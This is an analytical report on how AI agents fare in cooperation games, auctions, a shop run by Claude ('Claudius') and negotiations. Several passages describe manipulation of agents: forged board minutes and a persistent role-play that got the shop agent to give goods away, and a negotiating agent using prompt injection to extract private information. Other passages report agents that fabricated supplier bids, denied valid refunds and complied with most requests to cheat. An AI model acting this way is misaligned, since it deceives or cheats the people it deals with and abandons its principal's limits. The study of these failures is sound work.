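Anwar and Georgalos show that an agent can get people to cooperate while almost never betraying them. They had 234 people play repeated games, most of them against GPT-5.2. Without any chat, participants cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single conversation before the game raised this to 84%, and talking before every round added less than one percentage point. When they could talk before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person.

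GPT-5.2 nearly always cooperated on its first move, then mostly copied its partner's previous move. When cooperation broke down, the human had almost always defected first. The experiment had no group of people playing each other without chat, so it can't show whether the 49% is partly due to people treating a machine worse than they would treat a person.

These results are probably consistent. In Wang and colleagues' games, people met a new partner every round, so defecting against a generous agent had no consequences. In the repeated games, defecting against GPT-5.2 soon had consequences for the person who did it. Conversation seems to help people agree to cooperate, but it doesn't protect an agent that will never respond to bad treatment.

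Many models tend to be generous by default. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) found that several open models cooperated more than 80% of the time with changing partners, compared with 28.5% for people. This would make such an agent more profitable to exploit than a human stranger. At the payoffs in the table, someone who always defects would earn 33 points a round from a partner who cooperates 80% of the time, and about 23 from one who cooperates as often as people did.

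### Bidding against a machine

What people believe about an opponent may affect how aggressively they bid in an auction. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, tested this with 1,395 participants in 1,033 pairs. Each pair, either two people or a person and an agent, played 30 rounds for a prize of 100 points. Both players paid their final bid, but only the higher bidder won the prize.

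This rule pushes both bidders to keep raising their bids. If the prize is worth 100, you have bid 95 and your opponent has bid 100, you lose 95 by giving up but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. So you go on, and your opponent then faces the same choice. In 14.2% of pairs, the average price was higher than the value of the prize.

Ferraz and Houf told some participants exactly which type of opponent they faced: a human, an AI trained to imitate humans or an AI trained to play optimally. Others were told that they had an even chance of facing either of two types, or only that they faced "an AI" or "an opponent". Every description was true, but the same description could apply to different opponents, so the researchers could separate the effect of the description from the effect of the opponent.

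| Opponent named as certain or possible | Change in median price, as a share of the prize | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|
| A human | +6.7% | Yes |
| An AI trained to imitate humans | +0.3% | No |
| An AI, with no further detail | −3.2% | No |
| An AI trained to play optimally | −8.8% | Yes |

Facing an agent lowered the median price by 9.3% of the prize, whatever the person had heard. The lower prices seem to come from how the agents bid rather than from people going easier on machines, since the amount people added to the price hardly changed.

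Although rounds with an agent were cheaper, both players finished with a profit in only 5.1% of pairs with an agent, compared with 14.9% of human pairs. Two people sometimes stopped competing and took turns winning at low prices. The agents rarely did this, perhaps because only 28 of the 206 human pairs they had learned from did so.

The descriptions mattered even though many people doubted them. Of the participants who were told that their opponent was definitely human, 61.4% guessed afterwards that it had been an AI. Participants who expected an optimal player raised their own bids less often when they were already winning. Ferraz and Houf suggest that these participants may have seen no point in pushing such an opponent, but their data can't confirm this. Each session used only one description, so other differences between sessions could have affected the results. The agents were small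 programs that could only bid, so participants had no chance to persuade them.

### Talking a shopkeeper out of its stock

Whoever runs a shop has to deal with persuasion all day. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, put an agent in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service.

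Staff soon talked Claudius into issuing discount codes and used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered staff 25% off when staff were 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

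Some of the losses came simply from bad business decisions. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without checking them. It also passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It could refuse requests, as it did when people asked for harmful substances, but it rarely turned down a friendly request for a better price.

In the next phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. It could see what each item had cost, keep records of its customers and collect payment before ordering. New instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, which Anthropic counts among the most useful changes. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

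Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, partly because staff had begun to tire of asking for deals, and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and the shop gave away money in other ways as refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite its manager, and notes that the two agents had the same weaknesses because they ran on the same model.

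More inventive requests still worked. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee told Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius ended up announcing that a staff member, Mihir, was the company's actual chief executive, and the project's organisers had to step in. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of these problems, because Claudius made decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

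### The newsroom trial

In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try both versions. Joanna Stern, who ran the machine for the paper, writes in an article carried by To Vima that the original version held firm while only a few colleagues could write to it, before nearly 70 journalists joined the chat.

One reporter spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It then made everything free for a day. Another journalist later made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told Claudius it had broken the rule, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Prices went to zero again. Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

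After a week, Anthropic switched to the newer version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour Cash in charge. For a while, it rejected requests for lower prices. Then the reporter who had invented the Soviet machine forged a company document and the minutes of a board meeting that never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's authority and all for-profit activities. Claudius passed this on to Cash, who eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

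Persistence helps customers because they need only one attempt to work. If each message had a 2% chance of success, independent of the others, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of 140 messages succeeded (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁰). The real odds may be worse for the shop, since people learn from each refusal. A human shopkeeper would probably have stopped answering long before the hundredth message.

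Claude Sonnet 4.5 had resisted nearly all the fake awards and hidden instructions in Magentic Marketplace, the simulated market described earlier. Those attacks were prepared in advance, whereas the reporter could see what failed and try something else. Anthropic also says the newsroom model had fewer safeguards than the Claude models it offers to the public. Passing a fixed set of attacks is therefore limited evidence that an agent can resist people who have time to experiment.

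The journalists were invited to cause trouble and had fun doing it, so the trial doesn't show how often ordinary customers would try to do the same. It does show that some of the methods take no technical skill, since anyone who can write a plausible memo could have forged those minutes.

### How text can misdirect an agent

Forged meeting minutes can deceive an agent because its language model receives nearly everything as text. The principal's instructions, a customer's messages and the contents of an attached document all arrive in one long sequence. Developers label the parts and train models to give the principal's instructions more weight. But the model still has to judge what each passage means and how much authority it carries, and a well-written forgery can look much like a real change of policy.

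A shop assistant who received such minutes could phone the owner. An agent can do something similar only if it has a trustworthy way to check, and asking a second agent that reads the same forgery doesn't provide that. A long message history may make the problem worse. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the growing number of messages had made it easier for Claudius to lose track of its goals.

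The same weakness affects any agent that reads web pages, emails or product descriptions written by strangers. The agent can't ignore all such text, because it has to read what customers write in order to serve them.

As with the database that Replit's agent deleted, a technical barrier is more reliable than an instruction. Checkout software could refuse any price below cost unless a manager lifted the restriction with their own login. The forged minutes might still have convinced Claudius, but they would not have changed the prices. Such limits reduce flexibility, since a shop sometimes has good reason to sell old sandwiches at a loss.

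### Cars that always stop

People could exploit predictable machines on the street too. Pedestrians usually can't be sure that a human driver has seen them and will brake, so they have a good reason to wait for a gap. If they know that an automated car will always stop, they can step out whenever it saves them time.

LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021), a university statement about the original exploitation experiments, applies this argument to cars joining traffic. If nobody lets automated cars in, they will form traffic jams of their own. The philosopher Ophelia Deroy, one of the researchers, argues that small selfish acts like these can have much larger effects on society.

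There is some evidence that human drivers take advantage of automated cars. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which drivers at junctions were more likely to deny the right of way to an automated car than to another human driver. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people in China found it more acceptable to mistreat automated vehicles than human-driven ones. Neither finding measures how often pedestrians step out in front of automated cars, so the claim that pedestrians will take advantage of them remains a prediction. Games played for a few dollars are weak support for it, because a pedestrian who wrongly guesses that a car will stop could die.

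The effects of pedestrians stepping out in front of automated cars might not all be bad. Someone who now waits several minutes to cross a busy road could cross safely, delaying the passengers only briefly. It would become a problem if so many people stepped out that the cars barely moved. A visible sign that a car is automated would help pedestrians predict what it will do, but it would also help them identify which cars they can safely hold up.

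### What to tell the other side

Telling people that they are dealing with an agent lets them protect themselves, but it may also make them less cooperative or show them an easy target. Usman, who drove his family to a pickup that Muse had arranged, would have benefited from knowing that Muse was an agent. But the seller, whose agent was already accepting lowball offers, might have received more of them if buyers had known.

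People who delegate to an AI have some reason not to disclose it. In the ChatGPT experiment, Dvorak and colleagues found that participants handed 41% of their decisions to the AI when the other side couldn't tell, and 38% when it could. Participants also considered hidden use slightly more appropriate than disclosed use.

The case for hiding agents still looks weak. Cooperation dropped by 7 percentage points in a game where nobody could talk, and experiments that allowed conversation suggest that a fair or responsive agent can avoid this drop without hiding. Concealment also leaves people like Usman to bear the consequences of mistakes.

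The wording of a disclosure also matters. In the auction, describing the agent only as "an AI" had no clear effect, but describing it as "trained to play optimally" made people compete less hard. An honest description of an agent's limits might also change how people behave. For example, if a shop told customers that its agent cannot change prices, they would have no reason to spend hours trying to talk it into a discount.

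Saying whom the agent acts for may also help. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when they knew that its earnings went to a person. A buyer who reads "I am an AI agent answering for Matt" would know that Matt loses when the agent gives in. This probably won't remove the whole gap, since the participants who cooperated less with ChatGPT knew that it was playing for somebody. The report later discusses what the law should require.

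### When the agent gets tougher

A company that keeps losing money to persuasive customers will want a firmer agent, but simulations from 2026 suggest that firmness can cause problems too. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 earned far more than rival models over a simulated year, partly by avoiding refunds and coordinating prices. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, a later model invented supplier bids, broke agreements with other agents and ignored complaints that warranted refunds. No real customers lost money, and the models might behave differently in a real shop. But a company that judged its agent by profit alone would have seen the missing refunds as a success.

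If a shop gets 1,000 refund requests of $10 each and 50 are dishonest, an agent that pays everyone loses $500 to cheats. A stricter agent that rejects 80% of the dishonest requests saves $400, but if it also rejects 10% of the honest ones, 95 customers lose a total of $950 they are owed. The shop is $1,350 better off, so an agent trained only on profit would learn to be strict, even though honest customers lose more than twice what the shop saves from cheats.

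GPT-5.2 was more discriminating in the repeated games. It started out cooperative and became tough only with people who had defected. A shop could copy this by paying small refunds without argument, up to a limit for each customer, and sending larger or repeated claims to staff. Someone who bought one stale sandwich would get her money back, and a customer with forged board minutes could get no more than the limit before a person read them.

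## When does bargaining through agents leave people worse off?

A shop can protect itself by setting fixed prices, but used car prices, rents and salaries are rarely fixed. What people pay or earn then depends partly on who bargains for them, and those who use an agent may get a poor deal without knowing it.

### What there is to divide

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had agents haggle over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000, and the buyer could go to a dealer and pay $22,000. The bargaining range lies between the seller's lowest acceptable price and the buyer's highest, so here it runs from $18,000 to $22,000. Any price inside the range leaves both better off than no deal, and their gains always add up to $4,000. If the seller's lowest price is *S*, the buyer's highest is *B*, and the seller wins a share *λ* of the total gain,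 the price is

*S* + *λ*(*B* − *S*).

Suppose a seller will accept no less than $18,000 and a buyer will pay no more than $22,000. Splitting the $4,000 difference evenly gives a price of $20,000. If the seller's agent wins 60% of it, the price is $20,400, and the buyer pays the extra $400. Negotiators raise their share by working out the other side's limit, hiding their own, and seeming ready to walk away.

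Winning a larger share only moves money from one side to the other. But a poor agent can fail to close a deal that would have suited both sides, which loses the whole $4,000 they would have shared. Or it can agree to pay $23,000, which leaves the buyer worse off than having no deal.

### A week of trading at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured these differences with people's own belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each had $100 to spend. In interviews that took less than ten minutes, they told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. For a week, the agents posted listings on Slack, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

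Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants answered a survey about all four markets before learning which one was real and how they differed. The real one was an all-Opus market, where agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then exchanged the goods in person.

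Opus did better than Haiku as both seller and buyer. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. A folding bike in need of repair sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same seller and buyer both times. People in the real market made an average of 5.4 deals each, so at about $2.50 a deal, someone with the weaker agent would have lost roughly $13 over the week.

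Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Some of these may have been deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made, because stronger agents did not clearly increase the total number of deals. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals, while the four markets averaged about 196.

Comparing raw averages makes the gap look larger. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55, but these averages cover different items. If Haiku buyers happened to choose snowboards while Opus buyers chose ping-pong balls, the averages would differ even if both haggled equally well. The smaller estimates are more reliable because they compare prices for the same item across markets, and because chance decided who got which model. By those estimates, people with Haiku buyers paid $2.45 more, less than half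 the raw gap. Some doubt remains because only completed deals have a price, and Anthropic notes that even these estimates might be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities.

The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents at 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents at 4.06. They gave these ratings after seeing the results of all four markets. An average near 4 could also result from deals that seemed unfair in opposite directions.

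Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher. This split could easily be chance, but the group was too small for a good test. If 61% of people really preferred what Opus got them, a sample of 28 would show a statistically clear preference only about one time in six.

The traders were volunteers and coworkers at the company that makes the agents. One asked Claude to make him seem nice because he would be dealing with coworkers. They had little reason to build agents that cheated each other, and no businesses took part. The experiment therefore can't show how Haiku would fare against a professional dealer's agent, or whether people would notice a bad deal on a flat or a car.

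It also had no market in which people haggled for themselves, so although Haiku users did worse than Opus users, they may still have done better than they would have alone. Agents could also make mistakes unrelated to price, and one bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

### Agents that break their limits

Haiku's deals were mostly a little worse than they could have been. In simulations, weaker agents have also made deals that no sensible principal would accept. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had one of five budgets. The lowest budget was below the seller's cost, so no price could suit both sides and the right decision was to walk away.

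As a buyer, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, exceeded its user's budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 did so in 6.3%, compared with 2.7% for o3 and 0.5% for DeepSeek-V3. Models overspent only when the budget was below the retail price, so people with little to spend were most at risk. As a seller, Qwen2.5-7B accepted a price below cost in 7.9% of cases. Weak models also kept haggling as buyers after the seller had named a final price, sometimes until they reached the 30-round limit.

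Generous budgets led to a different mistake. Some buyers' agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, despite instructions to avoid this. The seller then aimed for that figure, and the buyer paid more than the retail price. In the Camry example, a seller who learns that *B* is $22,000 has no reason to accept $20,000. Agents with larger budgets also haggled less, and average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points between budgets. Agents' tendency to accept the first proposal they receive can similarly cost a buyer money.

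A buyer could protect themselves by telling their agent a lower budget than their real one, but an agent told that the limit is $19,000 will turn down a car at $19,500 that the buyer would gladly have bought.

Zhu and colleagues also compared weak and strong agents in 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. Against DeepSeek-R1, buyers using GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model paid 1% to 2% more than a DeepSeek-R1 buyer did. Sellers using the same weak models accepted 7% to 14% less, and their profits fell by a larger percentage because their costs stayed the same.

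These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the better ones rarely broke their limits even then, so error rates are probably lower for the best agents now. A payment card with a hard cap would keep any model from going over budget, but an agent could still overpay within the cap, for example by paying $21,900 for a car it could have bought for $19,000.

### Better models or better instructions

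The evidence conflicts on whether a better model is all that matters. If it were, people could solve the problem by paying for one. In Project Deal, people who told their agents to bargain aggressively gained nothing measurable. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but nearly all of that difference was explained by their initial asking prices, which were about $26 higher.

In the Camry experiment, by contrast, better models made little difference, but the instructions mattered a lot. Participants wrote a playbook for an agent that would play both buyer and seller, tested it as often as they liked and earned a bonus that depended on the result. The wording of the instructions accounted for about 63% of the variation in outcomes. The writers' own characteristics accounted for about 17%, even though the agents had no information about who wrote their instructions.

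Anthropic acknowledges the tension with this result, and the interviews may explain it. Claude questioned every participant in Project Deal, so even someone with nothing clever to say got an agent with clear prices and preferences. A Camry participant's agent had only the playbook to work from, even if it was vague. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which separates the effects of a model's capability, its provider and its prompt, similarly warns against treating the shares agents win under one set of prompts as evidence of a built-in bias.

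Telling an agent to be tough can leave its user worse off. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes a 2025 contest at MIT in which people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents, which then held over 180,000 negotiations. Cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse. They sometimes won good terms, but their negotiations more often ended without a deal. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal in 90% of its Camry negotiations and wins half of the $4,000 gain each time, while a ruthless one reaches a deal in 60% and wins 65% of the gain. The warm agent averages $1,800 per negotiation and the ruthless one $1,560.

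One of the agents that won the most for itself used prompt injection to get its counterparts to reveal private information. A person would probably have found the request odd and refused.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates

When people bargain over several things at once, a skilled agent can increase the total gain as well as its own share. In *Choose Your Agent*, 243 people played a game in groups of three, swapping coloured chips that each player valued differently. A good swap gave each side chips it valued more than the ones it gave up. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. An adviser suggested a move that the player could change, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate moved for the player. Players could ignore the help on any turn.

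In an earlier experiment, groups without AI achieved 53.7% of the largest possible gain. Access to a delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a coach and 0.6 for an adviser. But many participants valued staying in control, and only 19% said they would choose the delegate if they played again, while 44% preferred the adviser and 21% wanted no AI.

Players' control over whether to follow the advice seems to have reduced its benefit. Accepted trades that began with the adviser produced an average gain of 3.2 points, compared with 2.7 for trades players devised alone in the same games. But players changed 29% of the adviser's suggested offers, more often making the trade smaller than larger, and only 30.5% of players changed an offer after hearing from the coach.

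The case for the delegate is weaker than these averages suggest. Its estimated effect could be due to chance after a correction for testing three kinds of help at once (*p* = 0.10). That estimate would also put groups with a delegate at about 62% of the possible gain, more than the 59.5% that groups made up entirely of agents reached in simulation. Part of the increase may come from comparing these players with people in a different experiment.

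Players who chose not to use the delegate gained 21.6% more than players in the earlier groups, and slightly more than those who used it. This, too, could be chance, and people who declined help may have been better at the game. Still, there was no sign that the agents profited by taking advantage of people who played for themselves. The game concealed who was using AI, so players had no reason to treat an agent's offers differently, but they might do so outside the laboratory.

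### People bargaining against agents

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people in Osaka divide 100 points with another person or with GPT-5.4. The first player proposed a split, and the second could accept it or make a counteroffer. If the first player rejected the counteroffer, the first player made a final offer. Each delay cut the first player's points to 60% of their previous value and the second player's to 40%.

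People earned about 43.6 points on average against another person and 44.1 against the agent, after subtracting a fixed participation fee. They offered the agent less, 38.2 points compared with 41.7 for a person. However, 1.9% of negotiations with the agent ended without a deal, compared with 8.5% between people.

People did this well partly because GPT-5.4 opened by offering them 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds, far more than a purely selfish player would need to offer. If both players care only about points, the first player can claim all 100 in the final offer, when they are worth 36 (100 × 0.6²). To avoid reaching that stage, the second player has to offer the first player 60 points one step earlier, which are also worth 36. That leaves the second player with 40 points, worth only 16 after the delay, so an opening offer of 16 should be enough.

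People would probably reject an offer of 16 as an insult, but a company's agent could look for the lowest offer they would accept. Fu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Huang in which people playing retailers negotiated with AI suppliers. The results were mostly similar to those of negotiations between people. But when the retailers carried the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, the AI suppliers got higher prices at the retailers' expense.

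A principal may also lose because others offer less to an agent than to a person. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played in groups of three. Each group divided 12 points per round, and any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but everyone was human. In groups with both labels, the players labelled AI earned £0.725 per round and the others £0.879, a gap of about 18%. Most of the gap arose because players labelled AI got smaller shares in the deals they joined, rather than because they were left out of deals.

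Telling some groups that the AI was acting for a human hardly changed the gap. In Osaka, people accepted 97.6% of the agent's unequal offers when its points might count towards another person's pay, compared with 86% otherwise, but they didn't offer it more. Saying that an agent represents a human may therefore help less than older experiments with computer players suggested. No real agents took part in the label experiment, so a skilled one might recover some of the 18%, but it would start at a disadvantage.

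### Asking for profit without asking for lies

An agent can also win a larger share by lying. If the Camry seller's agent invents another buyer who has offered $21,000, the real buyer may pay $21,500 for a car they could have bought for $20,000. The seller might never have told this lie in person, and may not have asked the agent to tell it.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this kind of delegation. In the simplest, people saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could gain by exaggerating. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others left the reporting to a machine.

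| Who reported the rolls | What the person had to specify | People who chose honesty |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Each number | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Which of three sets of past reports to learn from | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | A dial setting between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

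The results were nearly the same in a second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate.

Vagueness seems to make the difference. Someone who writes "if I roll a 1, report a 6" has spelled out a lie and has to see themselves as a person who did so, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can get the same false report without putting it into words. Some participants may have chosen a middle setting without picturing a false report, in which case the 15% overstates how many were willing to cheat. But ordinary instructions are vague in the same way, since "Get me the best price you can" doesn't tell the agent whether it may invent a rival buyer.

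Written instructions led to less cheating than the dial. When 390 people wrote to an agent in their own words, about a quarter of their instructions asked for some dishonesty, and they asked human and machine agents for it about equally often. But in this game and another about tax, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 60% to 95%. If ten sellers told their agents to lie outright, human agents would tell about three or four of those lies and the models between six and ten.

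The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and newer ones may refuse more often. But the model that invented supplier bids in a simulated vending business was from 2026. Neither the die game nor the tax game involved bargaining, where a buyer who suspects a lie can ask questions or walk away. An agent's messages also leave a written record, which may make its lies easier to prove than a salesman's.

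Köbis and colleagues found that a general reminder about fairness worked less well than a specific ban added to the end of the user's instructions: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." In a market, the principal who writes the instructions may profit from lying and has no reason to add such a ban. The platform or the agent's developer would have to add it, and would have to anticipate lies such as invented buyers, hidden defects and false deadlines. A developer could also have the agent ask the principal questions before it starts, such as whether it may mention other offers and what those offers are, so that a principal who wants it to bluff would have to say so.

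### From small gaps to lasting inequality

Both Anthropic and Zhu and colleagues worry that better agents will widen economic inequality. A gap of $2.50 per deal does not by itself show this, because the losses would mostly even out over many deals unless the same people kept using weaker agents.

There are reasons to expect the gap among consumers to shrink. A better agent is easy to copy, unlike a talented human negotiator, and someone who can't afford it every day could still pay for it when buying a car. If it won an extra 10% of the Camry's bargaining range, the buyer would save $400. The gap between models also disappears when everyone uses the same one, as in Project Deal's all-Opus markets.

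The gap between consumers and companies looks harder to close. If a better agent gains $2.50 per deal, a consumer who makes ten deals a year should pay no more than $25 a year for it. A retailer that makes a million deals a year could spend up to $2.5 million a year improving its agent and testing it against its customers' agents. When two agents haggle over a price, one side gains what the other loses, so a cheap and capable agent may still lose to a better one.

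People also can't leave a bad agent if they don't realize it's bad, which is why the fairness ratings in Project Deal are worrying. But agents are easier to test than people. A consumer group could run the same sale a thousand times with each agent and publish the average price.

The strongest reason to doubt that agents will increase inequality is that people are already unequal at bargaining. Some accept the first price because they hate haggling or don't know what a car is worth. They could gain far more from getting an average agent than from then replacing it with an excellent one. *Choose Your Agent* offers slight evidence of this, since people who found the game more demanding earned less and were more likely to want AI help. However, the people who want that help would also bear any penalty for having an AI represent them.

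The Camry experiment is the best evidence against the hope that agents will make bargaining outcomes more equal, because it compared agents with people who haggled over the same car. Outcomes were at least as unequal between agents as between people. Differences linked to gender and personality were sometimes the reverse of those in human bargaining. *Agentic Interactions* attributes part of the inequality to "machine fluency", the ability to tell an agent effectively what you want.

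But participants in that experiment had to write a whole strategy themselves, which is hard for someone who dislikes bargaining. In Project Deal, participants had the much easier task of answering Claude's interview questions, and the tone they requested made no measurable difference to their prices. Having half of the Camry participants answer an agent's questions while the other half wrote their own strategies would have shown how much of this inequality a few good questions can remove.

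## What happens to the whole group as the share of agents grows?

When two agents haggle over a car, a weak one mostly costs its own principal money. With roads, clinics and computer servers, how well a choice turns out depends on how many others make it. An empty coast road is a sensible route for one driver, but if a navigation app recommends it to 10,000 drivers and they all take it, the road will jam.

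People usually respond to such a message in different ways. Some ignore the app, some always take the coast road, and some stay put because they expect everyone else to move. But copies of one model that read the same message tend to reason alike and reach the same answer. Each can have a plausible reason for its choice even when the group does badly. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem in simulated financial markets, where agents stopped stabilising the market once they all relied on the same information.

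### Two roads and one warning

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents commute every morning by one of two identical roads. If *n* of the *N* drivers choose a road, the journey on it takes

20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes.

With an even split, everyone takes 60 minutes. A nearly empty road takes about 20 and a road that everybody uses takes 100. If *p* is the share of drivers on one road, the average journey for the whole group is

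60 + 160 × (*p* − ½)² minutes.

Small imbalances therefore cost little and large ones cost a lot.

Each agent was a separate copy of GPT-5.4-mini, used without extended reasoning. The researchers gave it the rules and a record of its own last five journeys, and prompted it to consider how other drivers might react. They compared four versions of the daily traffic broadcast, with ten runs of 60 days each.

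| Daily broadcast | Average journey | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Nearly all changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes | About 70% took the road that had been quicker |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 minutes | About half followed the tip |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers might follow it | 95 minutes | About 96% crowded onto one road and stayed there |

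The one-sentence warning added about half an hour to the average journey. On a day when 47 agents took one road and 3 took the other, those on the crowded road needed 95 minutes, though any one of them could have switched and arrived in 26. They stayed because they expected the others to switch. In one run that the researchers examined closely, 89% of the reasons the agents gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. Since hardly anyone moved, the next day's broadcast named the same empty road and repeated the warning. The researchers continued all ten runs to day 100, and none recovered.

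If every agent had simply flipped a coin, the average would have been 60.8 minutes.

In another set of runs, the researchers replaced the warning with plain travel times on day 31. At least 96% of the agents took the empty road that morning, which moved the jam there. The average settled at around 70 minutes after several more days.

Human groups did much better. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 people, put them in twelve groups of 20 and paid a bonus for shorter journeys. The six groups that saw the previous day's travel times averaged 62.0 minutes, and the six that saw the tip and the warning averaged 61.8. Groups of 20 agents given the same broadcasts averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively.

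The human groups probably stayed balanced because their members had different habits. Some people nearly always followed the tip, others nearly always avoided it, and most kept the same tendency throughout the game. Under the warning, 98 of 100 agents followed the tip less than a tenth of the time, but only 11 of 120 people did. The comparison isn't exact, because the human players weren't asked to think about how others would react.

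### Who pays when people and agents share the road

The researchers then put 5, 10 or 15 agents into groups of 20, with eight groups for each number of agents, and showed everyone the tip and the warning. The people knew that some players were AI, but not how many. The top and bottom rows of the table come from the separate all-human and all-agent experiments.

| Agents among 20 drivers | Whole group | People | Agents |
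|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 minutes | 61.8 | – |
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 61.9 minutes | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 71.0 minutes | 43.5 | 80.2 |
| 20 | about 96 minutes | – | about 96 |

Suppose all 15 agents take one road and all 5 people take the other. The agents' road takes 20 + 80 × 15/20 = 80 minutes, and the people's road takes 20 + 80 × 5/20 = 40. The average for all 20 drivers is 70. The observed figures were very close to these, because the agents kept avoiding the road named in the tip and people learned to take it. In the groups with 15 agents, people chose that road 62% of the time in the first few rounds and 95% in the last ten.

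They did so without knowing who they were playing with. Asked afterwards what percentage of their group was AI, people guessed 63% on average when the true figure was 25%, and 69% when it was 75%. They only needed to stay on a road after a quick journey and leave it after a slow one.

A transport authority that looked only at the average would miss much of the difference between agents and people. With ten agents, the average was 61.9 minutes, almost the same as with none, but agents already took about nine minutes longer than people. With 15 agents, the average was 71 minutes, far below the 96 of an all-agent group, but agents took nearly twice as long as people.

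If these agents had been driving for someone, the people who delegated would have lost time, while strangers on the two roads gained. Usman, by contrast, lost an evening to a stranger's agent when he drove to a pickup that nobody had told the seller about. A principal whose agent was stuck in the 80-minute jam could save about 36 minutes by taking back the wheel and switching roads, since the trip would take 44 minutes with six people on the other road. But a principal who only learns that traffic was heavy again has no obvious reason to blame the agent.

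People gained because they had a free alternative and daily feedback about it. They would have had neither if the agents had all rushed to buy the same batch of concert tickets.

People's ability to compensate also has a limit. As long as agents are no more than half the group, people can balance the roads however much the agents crowd together. If *k* of the *N* drivers are agents on one road and *k* is more than half, the average can't fall below

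60 + 160 × (*k*/*N* − ½)² minutes,

even if every person takes the other road. That is 70 minutes with 15 agents out of 20 and about 86 with 18. If agents become common gradually, the average may therefore look healthy for a long time and then worsen quickly.

### How far the result carries over

The direction of the effect was more consistent than its size. The warning also pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash away from the less crowded road, but it added only about 3 and 5 minutes to their journeys, respectively. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned before choosing, the average journey under the warning took 70 to 75 minutes, compared with about 92 in similar runs without reasoning.

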